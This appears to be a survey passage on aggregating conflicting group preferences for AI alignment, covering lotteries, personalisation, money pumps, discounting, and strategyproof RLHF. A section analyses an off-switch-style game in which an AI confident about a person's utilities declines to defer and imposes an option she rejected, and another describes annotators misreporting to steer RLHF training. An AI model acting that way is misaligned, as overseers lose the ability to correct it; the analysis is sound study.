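| 40%, 30%, 30% | 40%, 20%, 40% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| 49%, 25.5%, 25.5% | 49%, 2%, 49% | 49%, 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 51%, 24.5%, 24.5% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 51%, 24.5%, 24.5% |

Ideally, the method would give each answer as often as people rank it first, as if by drawing a person at random and giving that person's favourite. Pairwise win rates do not determine this share, but they do set a ceiling on it. Everyone whose favourite is A chooses A in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed A's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to this ceiling.

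In the table, the ceilings equal the true shares, but they can also be too high. With three equal groups and E on the menu, E's lowest win rate is one third even though nobody ranks it first, so A, B, C and E each get a quarter. In this case, the error favours E, a compromise that would never be chosen by picking a random person's favourite.

Making choices more proportional reduces majority support. Kim and colleagues proved that no rule can both give every first choice some minimum fraction of its proportional share and always pick an option that beats all others by a majority. They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films from the proportional lottery beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance, while the proportional method gave even the worst-served favourite about 49% of its proportional share.

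The method did worse when Kim and colleagues used it to train a small language model to answer questions about favourite colours. The worst-served colour got only 9% of its share. The win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for direct preference optimization.

An objection to both kinds of lottery is that some users get an answer their group rejects. With equal groups, a member of group 2 has a one in three chance of getting the full answer, which is worth 1 to her, while another user gets the warnings she wanted. Fair probabilities do not make the advice she receives any better. The objection is weaker when the same person asks many questions and the results even out, although repeated choices raise problems of their own. A lottery is also hard to justify when the assistant could give each user the answer that suits them.

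### Several answers, or different answers for different people

An assistant that shows A, B and C together lets members of each group pick their favourite. With thousands of possible answers, a short list has to leave some out. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) measure how well a list of k answers does by its win rate, the chance that a random user likes something on the list at least as much as a rival assistant's single answer. The best win rate any method can guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one answer, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

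No method can do better. Suppose people rank an enormous number of answers, with every possible order equally common. For any list of k answers and one rival outside it, each of these k + 1 answers is the favourite among them for an equal share of people, so 1/(k + 1) of people prefer the rival to every answer on the list.

Cai and Zheng reach the limit with a game in which each of k + 1 players submits one answer and wins if a random user likes it best. In a symmetric equilibrium, all the players draw their answers from the same lottery. Each wins 1/(k + 1) of the time, and none can win more often by changing strategy. An assistant that draws k answers independently from that lottery therefore loses to any rival at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

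Independent draws can repeat an answer. Three draws from an even lottery over A, B and C include all three answers only 22% of the time, whereas a planned list would always include them. Cai and Zheng still prefer independent draws, because training a model to produce whole lists is harder and a computer can generate separate answers in parallel.

Sampling repeatedly from an assistant trained by Nash learning does not work nearly as well. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, Nash learning always gives the first, so ten draws produce the same answer ten times and 49% of people still prefer the other. Cai and Zheng prove that no number of draws can raise the guarantee appreciably above one half.

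Even the best list may omit what a small minority wants. A list of nine answers with a 90% guarantee can still leave out the favourite of up to 10% of people. Users also have to read the list and recognise what suits them, which is a lot to ask of a worried patient. Cai and Zheng suggest that a second model could choose for the user, but that model would have to predict the user's preferences.

Other methods make this prediction before the assistant answers. In the medical example, giving each group its favourite answer provides far more than any single answer or lottery does.

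| What the assistant does | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 7 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| Always C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Always F | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| A, B or C with equal probability | 6.67 | 5.67 | 5.33 | 17.67 |
| The lottery that is best for the worst-off | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 17.80 |
| Each group's favourite | 10 | 10 | 9 | 29 |

Real groups overlap, because one user may be both a nurse and over 65. Training a separate assistant for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 assistants, most with very little data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that takes a user's group memberships as input and needs only one comparison per person. They prove that, with enough data, no group would on average much prefer any fixed lottery to the answers its members receive.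 A group's margin of error depends on how many of its members took part, so a group one tenth the size needs ten times as many comparisons overall for the same margin of error.

In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the average rating that its own best lottery would have achieved, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

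The benefit depends on choosing the right groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite that the assistant is free to give. If what the assistant knows about its users doesn't help predict their preferences, the worst-case bound is no better than for a single lottery. Demographic labels may often be poor predictors, since Ali and colleagues found considerable disagreement within every group they examined. A developer must also name the groups in advance, so the guarantee does not cover groups the developer leaves out.

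### When one action binds everyone

These approaches don't help when everyone has to live with the same action. If the hospital prints one leaflet containing both the full answer for group 1 and a referral for group 3, it creates a fourth option, which the groups would have to judge separately. An assistant that sends an email for a committee or sets the rules of an online forum faces the same restriction. The developer can still use a formula or a lottery here, or divide the outcome as the delegates could divide their budget.

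This problem can also arise for chat assistants. The table doesn't show why Group 2 values the full answer at 1. If its members just don't want to read that answer, they lose nothing when other people receive it. But if they think it leads people to take dangerous doses, they will object to anyone receiving it, and a list that contains it is no better for them than the answer alone. We get a total of 29 only by assuming that each group cares only about what its own members receive.

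### Asking, deferring and doing nothing

An assistant can also return the decision to the person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* analyses this as a game between an AI system and a person who has several utility functions. The system can carry out a new option, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets it proceed or switches it off. The status quo remains unless the new option is carried out. Payoffs are vectors, and the person accepts the new option only if its payoff dominates that of the status quo.

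If the person judges without error, no other move dominates deferring, whether or not the system is certain about what she wants. If she makes errors and the system knows her utilities exactly, some other move always dominates deferring. If she makes errors and the system is uncertain, the result depends on the case. The paper's objection to forced choices is based on these results. A person who must choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days, which looks like error. A system that is confident about her utilities then has a reason not to defer to her.

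The system may not defer even when no move dominates deferring. Suppose the assistant currently refers users to a doctor (C), the system proposes warnings (B), and the person wants to respect all three groups' utilities. She rejects B because it would make group 3 worse off. Deferring therefore leads to C and acting alone leads to B. Neither outcome dominates the other, so comparing payoffs permits the system either to defer or to impose B. To make deferral reliable, a developer has to add a rule, for example that the system may act alone only when its action dominates the status quo.

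Such a rule gives great power to whoever sets the status quo. The game has one person with several utilities, but the effect is more severe with three groups. If C is already in place, group 3 blocks every alternative and keeps its favourite answer. Group 1 can do the same if A is in place, and group 2 can if B is. If the assistant starts by refusing (D), every group will accept any of the other three answers, so the first one someone proposes becomes the new status quo and stays there. The rule doesn't require anyone to compare the groups' utilities, but only one group gets what it wants.

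Doing nothing is not neutral either, because for a chat assistant it usually means D, which every group ranks last.

Asking the user avoids these difficulties when she is the only person affected. This is personalisation based on her reply instead of a prediction. But questions take time, which can make a system less likely to ask. In a version of the game with a single utility function and a penalty for each message, a system with no uncertainty about the person's utilities never defers, even if she makes no errors. When other people are affected too, asking one user lets her decide for everyone, and asking a committee returns the dispute to the groups, who then need their own aggregation rule.

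### Can one policy be acceptable to every group?

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mission Impossible* that no single policy can align a language model with groups whose moral views conflict. In their model, each group labels every action in a given context acceptable or unacceptable. A policy is universally aligned if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. They assume that each group's judgments are consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some action, and that the system must do something substantive, so it can't satisfy everyone by refusing.

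This conclusion holds only when no answer is acceptable to every group, and disagreement about one action does not guarantee that. Suppose each group accepts any answer worth at least 5 to it. Group 1 accepts A and B, group 2 accepts B and C, and group 3 accepts A and C. No answer is acceptable to all three, so the conclusion holds. Now add E, worth 6, 7 and 6 to groups 1, 2 and 3. The groups still disagree about A, B and C, but an assistant that always gives E satisfies everyone. A developer may therefore be able to remove the impossibility by finding a better answer.

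A second result is that if each of N groups accepts only its own favourite action, an even lottery over those actions is aligned with nobody, because every group faces a chance of something it rejects. Habib and colleagues say that maximising welfare leads to the even lottery and cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem concerns misreporting preferences and does not imply an even lottery. If the groups are the same size, always taking group 1's action satisfies just as many people on average and is aligned with one group instead of none. The result is still a fair objection to lotteries for anyone who regards a group's moral limits as absolute.

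They also consider groups that tolerate some departures from their favourite action. Suppose each group gives its own favourite a value of 1 and every other group's favourite a value of 0.2, and is satisfied if the average is at least 0.5. With two groups, a lottery that chooses each favourite with equal probability gives each group an average of 0.6, which satisfies both. With three groups, the average falls to 0.47 and satisfies none. More generally, if each group values the other groups' favourites at ε and needs an average of at least τ, the lottery fails every group once the number of groups, N, exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε).

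The argument applies most directly to using a formula to pick one action. When no option is acceptable to every group, any such formula will pick something unacceptable to at least one group, and the choice of formula determines only which group. Offering a list of answers can avoid this problem. With a threshold of 5, for example, any two of A, B and C include at least one acceptable option for each of the three groups. Personalised answers also avoid it, provided that each group judges only what its own members receive.

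Whether a system may defer is less clear. Habib and colleagues rule out refusals and empty responses, but their formal condition requires only that at least one group accept the system's action. A clarifying question can meet that condition, and if every group is willing to be asked, it satisfies their definition of universal alignment until the user replies.

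## What goes wrong when such choices are repeated?

Picking any undominated option is safe when a system chooses once, but over a series of choices it can leave every group worse off. Suppose a hospital's assistant currently answers the medical question in full (A), and an engineer proposes switching to the answer with warnings (B). The unanimity order doesn't rank A against B, so the system may accept. The engineer then proposes replacing B with A−, an out-of-date version of the full answer worth 9.5, 0.5 and 4.5 to the three groups. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A− to B, but group 2 prefers B, so the system may accept again. It has then moved from A to A−, and every group has lost half a point.

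The losses can grow without limit. If the engineer keeps alternating between the two kinds of answer, and both get half a point worse for everyone at each step, every swap remains permissible. After 21 swaps, every group would prefer the refusal (D). A system that added up the utilities would avoid these losses because it would accept the move from A to B, which raises the total from 16 to 19, but reject the move to A−, whose total is 14.5.

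### The money-pump argument

Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. The usual target is a person with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a new professor who pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps to a job contract he likes better, and ends up with his original contract and $60 less. In the medical example, a system that followed majority votes would do much the same, moving through the majority cycle from A to C, then to B, then to A−. The unanimity order permits the bad swaps without requiring them, so a system that follows it might stop at B.

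Gustafsson argues that even permitting these two swaps is irrational, so rational preferences must be complete. By the second swap, A is no longer available, and B and A− are unranked. He holds that a choice should depend only on the options still open, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, so having given up A is no reason to refuse A−. The mistake must then be swapping A for B, which risked ending at A− and could not lead to anything better than A, so a cautious system would refuse that first swap.

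In a longer sequence, this caution works against the system. Every group values A−− half a point less than A−, and B− half a point less than B. The system starts with A and knows all four offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the sequence.

| Offer | If the system accepts | If the system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A− | It faces offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets A−− | It faces offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets B | It faces offer 4 |
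| 4 | It gets B− | It keeps A |

The system reasons backwards from the end:

1. At offer 4, A and B− are unranked, so it might choose either.
2. At offer 3, refusing might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything better than B. Caution requires it to accept B.
3. At offer 2, it is in effect choosing between A−− and B. These are unranked, so it might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and cannot lead to anything better than A−. Caution requires it to accept A−.

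The system takes A− straight away, although it could have kept A by refusing four times. Gustafsson does not claim that anyone is likely to meet this sequence, because he thinks the rationality of a set of preferences cannot depend on luck. A developer has more reason to care about likelihood, and four offers are unlikely to come in exactly this order. The two-swap sequence is a more practical worry because ordinary software updates could produce it.

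### Remembering earlier choices

One reply is to choose between whole plans. In the two-swap sequence, the system can keep A, swap to B and stop, or swap to B and then to A−. Keeping A dominates the third plan, so the system picks one of the first two and follows it.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes a rule for doing this: never choose an option worse than one already turned down. A system that gave up A for B must then refuse A−. The rule also protects against the four-offer sequence. A system that has refused A− can no longer take A−−, and one that has refused B can no longer take B−, so refusing an offer doesn't risk ending up with something worse than what was refused.

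Thornley shows that the rule never makes a system act against its preferences if the system foresees the offers and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the system declined A, and the rule now forbids an option because it is worse than A, leaving only an alternative that is even worse. By transitivity, that alternative is also worse than A, so a system that looked ahead would not have declined A.

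The drawback is that the assistant's behaviour depends on its history. Two assistants that both give answer B today may respond differently when offered A−, because one used to give A and the other did not. Anyone who wants to predict or audit such an assistant needs a record of what it has declined as well as a description of its preferences.

Decision-Tree Separability forbids this dependence, but the principle is less convincing for groups than for one person. If group 2 got its favourite answer last time, many people would see that as a reason to favour another group now. But Thornley's rule depends on which options were declined, not on which groups gave way. Once A is gone, refusing A− leaves groups 1 and 3 with 7 and 2 instead of 9.5 and 4.5, and it benefits the group that has already had its way.

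### Vetoes and bargains

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) instead compared a system with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto any change. The system accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off, so the assistant would stay with A and never start the sequence.

Besides favouring whoever likes the status quo, this policy can miss improvements. Suppose every group prefers A+, a version of the full answer, to A, but the assistant can reach A+ only by moving to B first. Groups 1 and 3 veto the move to B, so the assistant never reaches A+.

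Wentworth later withdrew his claim that such a committee has no reason to change. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members can all gain by trading vetoes. Its example is about pizza toppings, but the argument also works for the medical answers. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to start with A− or B and will receive one offer. If it has A−, it will be offered B, and if it has B, it will be offered A. Groups 1 and 3 would veto the switch from A− to B, and group 2 would veto the switch from B to A. If all three groups waive these vetoes, the assistant ends up with B or A instead of A− or B, and every group's expected utility rises by 0.25. When one kind of offer is more common than the other, the groups can waive their vetoes at random, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of B unchanged.

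After this bargain, the assistant behaves as if it ranked A above B and B above A−. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees of this kind will tend to reach a complete ranking through bargaining. Their argument, which they describe as informal, assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely. It does not determine which ranking the groups would negotiate in more complicated cases.

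A system that compares whole plans can make the same gain without a complete ranking. Before its starting point is known, it has four plans: accept both offers, accept only the first, accept only the second, or refuse both. Every group does better if it accepts both than if it refuses both, so it discards that last plan. The other three remain undominated.

Petersen (2023) develops this approach into a general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. At each step, the system considers the plans that are currently acceptable and avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier step. Petersen proves that a system following this rule never knowingly ends up with something worse than it could have had. The result holds whether the system makes a new plan at each step or reasons backwards from the end. For a system that makes new plans under uncertainty, the proof also assumes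 that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the system plans to do after it.

### Do repeated choices fix a ranking?

A system that never contradicts its past choices might gradually come to act as though it had ranked everything. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and argues that it does not happen when the system knows which choices may lie ahead. He compares the system to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

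In a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that a system which has picked a plan behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete, so the rule only moves the problem to the beginning. Petersen replied that the system might choose differently if it faced the same choice again, which would be impossible if it strictly preferred one option. Wentworth's point seems more important for disagreeing groups. If the assistant settles on B at the start and keeps to it, group 3 gets 2 every time, even though the rule would also have allowed C.

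Petersen agrees that some narrowing can occur when unforeseen options appear. A system that gave up A for B must refuse an unexpected offer of A−, as though it ranked B above A−. He proves a limit on this narrowing for options that fall into separate classes, where two options are ranked against each other only if they belong to the same class. However many choices the system makes, it remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. Better and worse versions of A, B and C could form three such classes. But the proof does not cover the full medical example, because D ranks below A, B and C and so would have to belong to every class.

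### When groups discount the future differently

Even if a developer knows every group's utilities and accepts a weighted sum, repeated choices cause trouble when some groups are more patient than others. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is normally below 1. It also usually assumes that rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that the second assumption fails for groups with different discount factors. He requires the following:

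- Expected utility: the preferences of each group, and the combined preferences, follow the expected value of some function.
- Dynamic consistency: each group's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match its preferences tomorrow, and the same is true of the combined preferences.
- Pareto indifference: if every group is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preferences are too.
- Two technical conditions: the method works for any combination of group preferences, and every group can affect the result.

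The conflict takes only a few lines to derive. Let V₁ and V₂ be two groups' values for a plan, r₁ and r₂ their rewards today, and V₁′ and V₂′ their values for the rest of the plan tomorrow. Then V₁ = r₁ + γ₁V₁′ and V₂ = r₂ + γ₂V₂′. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant. Today, the system therefore judges tomorrow's plans by

w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′,

but tomorrow it will judge them by

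w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′.

If the groups' interests can conflict in any way, these two formulas always agree only when γ₁ = γ₂.

Pitis illustrates the problem with a procrastinator, whose two objectives can stand for two groups. Each day, a system either plays or works. The first group gets 0.5 from each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The second gets 0.3 from each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the plans have these values:

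| Plan | Combined value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the system faces the same four values, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

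Letting the weights depend on history fixes this. After each step, the system multiplies each group's weight by that group's discount factor. After one day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so always working is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68. The system therefore starts work as planned. It has to store only one extra number per group, not its whole history.

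After ten days under this remedy, the patient group has more than 350 times the impatient group's weight. The impatient group accepted this on the first day, when it cared very little about the tenth, but its members may feel differently when that day arrives. Pitis acknowledges that strict dynamic consistency makes the first day's preferences decisive forever, which is hard to justify when later days belong to later generations.

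Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which gradually pulls the weights back towards the preferences people hold now. In one example, people's taste for play shifts over ten days towards playing only occasionally. With a moderately slow pull, the best policy is to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this policy is worth 3.105 out of a maximum of 3.20. If the system ignores past weights entirely, it plays for the first five days, and the value falls to 2.635. Pitis's axioms do not determine how fast to discount past weights, which is a judgment about fairness between earlier and later people.

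### When groups expect different things

Weights also shift when groups disagree about the facts. A system then generally cannot both respect unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility under one set of beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) respects unanimous preferences and drops the requirement of a single set of beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops and tests this result.

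Consider two groups and a system that makes one observation, o, before it acts. Group 1 gives o a probability of P₁(o), and group 2 gives it P₂(o). A policy π states what the system will do after each possible observation. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy looks better to both groups, each judging by its own beliefs. Provided that policies may randomise, every such policy maximises a weighted sum of the groups' expected utilities for some weights w₁ and w₂. Written out by observation, this sum is

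Σ [w₁P₁(o) × u₁(π(o)) + w₂P₂(o) × u₂(π(o))], taken over every possible o.

The system can choose its action for each observation separately, so it should maximise each term separately. Once it has seen o, it acts as if the groups' weights were w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). A group gains weight relative to the other if it gave the observation a higher probability. If the groups have the same beliefs, the ratio of the weights stays the same, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

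Desai and colleagues give the example of a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's camera and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 for an even split. If the cake looks green, Bob gets everything. Before the colour is known, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy and 20 from sharing, so both prefer the policy, which works like a bet on the colour.

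Each new observation shifts the weights again, and the shifts multiply together. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) interprets the weights as probabilities. The system acts as if it were unsure which party's world it was in, and updates by Bayes' rule. Desai and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where the first party believed every move would succeed and the second believed 20% would fail. Each party wanted the system to reach a different goal. The system first headed for the second party's goal. After eight successful moves, the second party's relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or 17% of its starting value, and the system turned towards the first party's goal. In a second run, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and could never recover.

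The losing side may regret the agreement. In the first run, the second party kept expecting a high reward until the system changed direction, when its estimate fell sharply. Desai and colleagues note that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

The agreement was also of doubtful value to begin with, because it is another case of spurious unanimity. Whatever colour the cake looks, the bet gives a total of 30, whereas sharing would give 40. Pitis argues that such policies are socially suboptimal when the system has better information than the people it serves, and recommends first trying to bring those people's probabilities together. If both came to think red and green equally likely, each would expect only 15 from the bet and would prefer to share.

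The shift in weight also affects decisions on subjects unrelated to the prediction. If a hospital's assistant followed this rule, a group that misjudged how warnings would affect doctor visits would have less influence over every later decision, including ones about privacy or tone, where its predictions have no bearing on what its members need.

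## Can groups gain by misreporting their preferences?

All the methods so far assume that the groups report their preferences honestly, but a group that knows how the developer will use its report may do better by lying. Suppose the developer chooses the answer with the highest total utility. In the medical example, if every group reports honestly, the developer chooses the answer with warnings (B), which beats the referral to a doctor (C) by 19 to 18 but is worth only 2 to group 3. If group 3 reports 0 for B and 10 for C, instead of its true utilities of 2 and 9, C wins by 19 to 17 and group 3 gets a utility of 9.

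The other groups can misreport too. If every group reports 10 for its favourite and 0 for everything else, A, B and C tie, and the totals contain no more information than a count of first choices. A group can also gain by misreporting when the rule is to choose the best answer for the worst-off group. C wins if every group reports honestly, but if group 1 reports 0 for C instead of 3, B wins and group 1 gets 7.

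Groups that submit only rankings can't exaggerate numbers, but they can still lie about the order. Under the Borda count, the rule that standard RLHF tends to follow, honest rankings leave A, B and C tied at 0.67. Every group ranks D, a refusal to answer, last. Group 3 can break the tie by reporting C, D, A, B, which lowers A and B to 0.56 and leaves C at 0.67. But if group 1 also reports A, D, B, C and group 2 reports B, D, C, A, the other answers get 0.44 each and D wins with 0.67, so the assistant refuses to answer.

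### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that very few rules have this property. As Pini and colleagues state it, their theorem covers rules that meet three conditions:

- At least two people each submit a strict, complete ranking, and the rule accepts any ranking.
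- The rule returns exactly one winner.
- There are at least three options, and each of them wins for some combination of rankings.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, which means that one particular person's favourite always wins.

One way to prove the theorem starts by showing that, under a strategyproof rule, a winning option A still wins if one person changes her ranking without moving A below any option she had ranked below it. If another option B won instead, someone could gain by misreporting. If she originally preferred B to A, she would have gained by submitting the new ranking. If she originally preferred A to B, the new ranking also puts A above B, so a person who sincerely held it would gain by submitting the old one.

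It follows that an option everyone ranks first must win. In any profile where that option wins, moving it to the top of each ranking and then rearranging the options below it cannot make it lose. Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite proved that, with three or more options, only dictatorships have both of these properties.

Relaxing the conditions allows better rules. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. So is choosing the median person's favourite when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, for example from less cautious to more cautious. Someone who wants more caution than the median can change the result only by claiming to want less than the median, which moves the result further from what they want. But this protection disappears if people can submit rankings that do not fit the line, like those of the groups in the medical example.

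A rule that uses chance can also be strategyproof. A random dictatorship picks a person at random, with fixed probabilities, and chooses that person's favourite. Gibbard showed in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lottery rules that always choose an option when everyone ranks it first. This result also assumes at least three options and unrestricted preferences.

### When the rule returns a set

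The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover a rule that returns several acceptable answers. To define what it means to gain by misreporting under such a rule, a developer has to specify how people compare sets of answers. For example, an optimist judges a set by its best member and a pessimist by its worst.

John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz circulated a theorem about such rules in 1992. Suppose there are at least three options and each can be the only winner for some combination of strict rankings. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, the rule has a weak dictator, someone whose favourite is always in the set. (For rules that return a ranking, the same term describes someone whom the ranking never contradicts.)

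*Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem* (Ianovski, 2016) attributes this version to Alan Taylor. In the original, people maximise expected utility and may hold almost any beliefs about which member of the set will finally win, as long as they give the best and worst members some chance. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) points out that earlier theorems required everyone to share the same beliefs. Ianovski proves that Taylor's version and the original cover the same rules. If a lie improves the best or the worst member, some utility function makes that improvement outweigh everything else. Conversely, if a person expects either the best or the worst member to win, with equal probability, a lie can help only by improving one of them.

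The undominated set of the unanimity order passes this test because an optimist's favourite is always in it and a pessimist cannot remove the member it likes least. The drawback is that every group is a weak dictator, which is why the set is so often large.

A group that expects a random draw from the set may still gain by lying. Suppose the weak compromise F, worth 5, 5 and 4 to the three groups, is available. The undominated set is then A, B, C and F, and an even draw is worth 5 to group 3. Groups 1 and 2 both prefer B to F. If group 3 falsely claims to prefer B too, B dominates F and F drops out. An even draw from A, B and C is worth 5.33 to group 3. Its best and worst members of the set are still C and B, so neither an optimist nor a pessimist would gain from this lie.

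Pini and colleagues use a stricter test, which also allows people to leave options unranked. A lie succeeds if it removes a winner while keeping one the person likes better. It also succeeds if it adds a winner that the person prefers to at least one of the winners under honest reporting, or doesn't rank below any of them. They prove that with at least two people and three options, each of which can be the only winner, any rule that passes this test has a weak dictator. Here, that means someone for whom the winners always include at least one option they rank nothing above.

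Group 3's lie about F succeeds under this definition, because it removes F while keeping A and C. The unanimity order therefore passes Duggan and Schwartz's test but fails this one. The stricter test can seem arbitrary when people cannot compare two options, because adding the second option to a set that contains only the first counts as a gain, but removing it again does not.

Choosing randomly between sets does not help much either. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) proves that random dictatorships are again the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity. It assumes that each person assigns fixed probabilities to the options and values a set by its expected utility, with the probabilities of the options in the set rescaled to sum to one.

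A developer could instead always show two answers. Duggan and Schwartz's theorem then does not apply, because no option can be the only winner. *Manipulability of consular election rules* (Ianovski and Wilson, 2016) proves that a strategyproof rule of this kind still has a dictator unless it splits into two separate rules that each choose one winner. For example, a rule that splits this way could hold one majority vote between A and B and another between C and D. Nobody gains by lying in either vote, and in the medical example the user sees A and C. But the result depends on how the developer pairs the answers. Pairing B with C and A with D leaves out C, while pairing A with C and B with D leaves out A.

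### Training on reports that may be dishonest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the trained assistant. In one example, two annotators judge answers by two features, say detail and caution. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about caution. One answer has 0.5 of each feature, and the other has 0.75 of detail and no caution. If both annotators report honestly, the balanced answer wins with a total reward of 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, the detailed answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. In true reward, she gains 0.25 and the other annotator loses 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, is vulnerable to the same lie.

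In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can make the assistant almost worthless to everybody. She claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about but that is common in an answer she slightly prefers. This works only if she can report a preference as strong as all the others' combined. With three or more annotators, scaling everyone's reward to the same overall size would block this attack, but not milder ones.

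Preventing every profitable lie can greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility. Suppose each annotator values her own favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at about 0. The second choice has an average utility of 0.99, but if the method follows a single annotator (a dictator), her favourite averages only about 1/k. With 1,000 annotators, the guarantee is at most 0.1% of the best achievable average. The loss can be much smaller in real cases. In the medical example, a random dictatorship is the even lottery over A, B and C, whose total is close to the highest.

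Kleine Buening and colleagues do better by restricting the problem. They fit a linear reward to each annotator's comparisons and take the median of the annotators' weights for each feature. If five annotators give caution weights of −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4, the median is 1, and the annotator at 4 cannot raise it by claiming 100. The method also accounts for estimation error by evaluating each possible assistant using the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

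Honesty is optimal only if the assistant can vary each feature independently. It then includes as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative, so a majority vote decides each feature. The example with two annotators breaks this assumption because adding detail reduces caution. Even when the assumption holds, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons.

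The method's bound on lost welfare is hard to use with typical feedback data. One part grows in proportion to the number of annotators and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. With ten times as many annotators, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. The bound also assumes that the median approaches the average as more annotators take part. This assumption fails if, for example, 60% of people mildly want less caution and 40% badly want more. The median then favours the 60%, however many people take part.

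### What honesty costs on real preferences

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each query offers two possible answers and that everyone's utility is linear in the answers' features. They summarise an assistant by its impact, which is the average over all queries of

(probability of giving the first answer − ½) × (first answer's features − second answer's features).

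If the first answer has 2 more points of detail and 1 fewer of caution than the second, and the assistant gives it 75% of the time, that query contributes +0.5 for detail and −0.25 for caution compared with a coin toss. A person's welfare, measured against the same baseline, is the sum of the average impacts on each feature, weighted by how much she values that feature. The impacts achievable by varying the probabilities form a convex set with flat faces, and each person's ideal assistant is at one of its corners.

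In this setting, a developer can hold a separate vote on each query. Each person's report counts only as a vote for one of the two answers, so exaggerating has no effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the method is strategyproof if an extra vote for an answer never makes the assistant less likely to give it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because each vote has only two options and welfare adds up across queries. It would apply again if a question had three possible answers. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that preferences about helpfulness and harm often cannot be separated, and that voting issue by issue can miss outcomes everyone would prefer.

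A random dictatorship is one such voting method, in which the probability of each answer equals its share of the vote. A single trained model can give every person the same welfare as this method, to any desired accuracy, so the developer does not need a separate model for each person. The method does worst when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way. The assistant then mostly follows the majority, and the loss can approach 100% of the achievable welfare.

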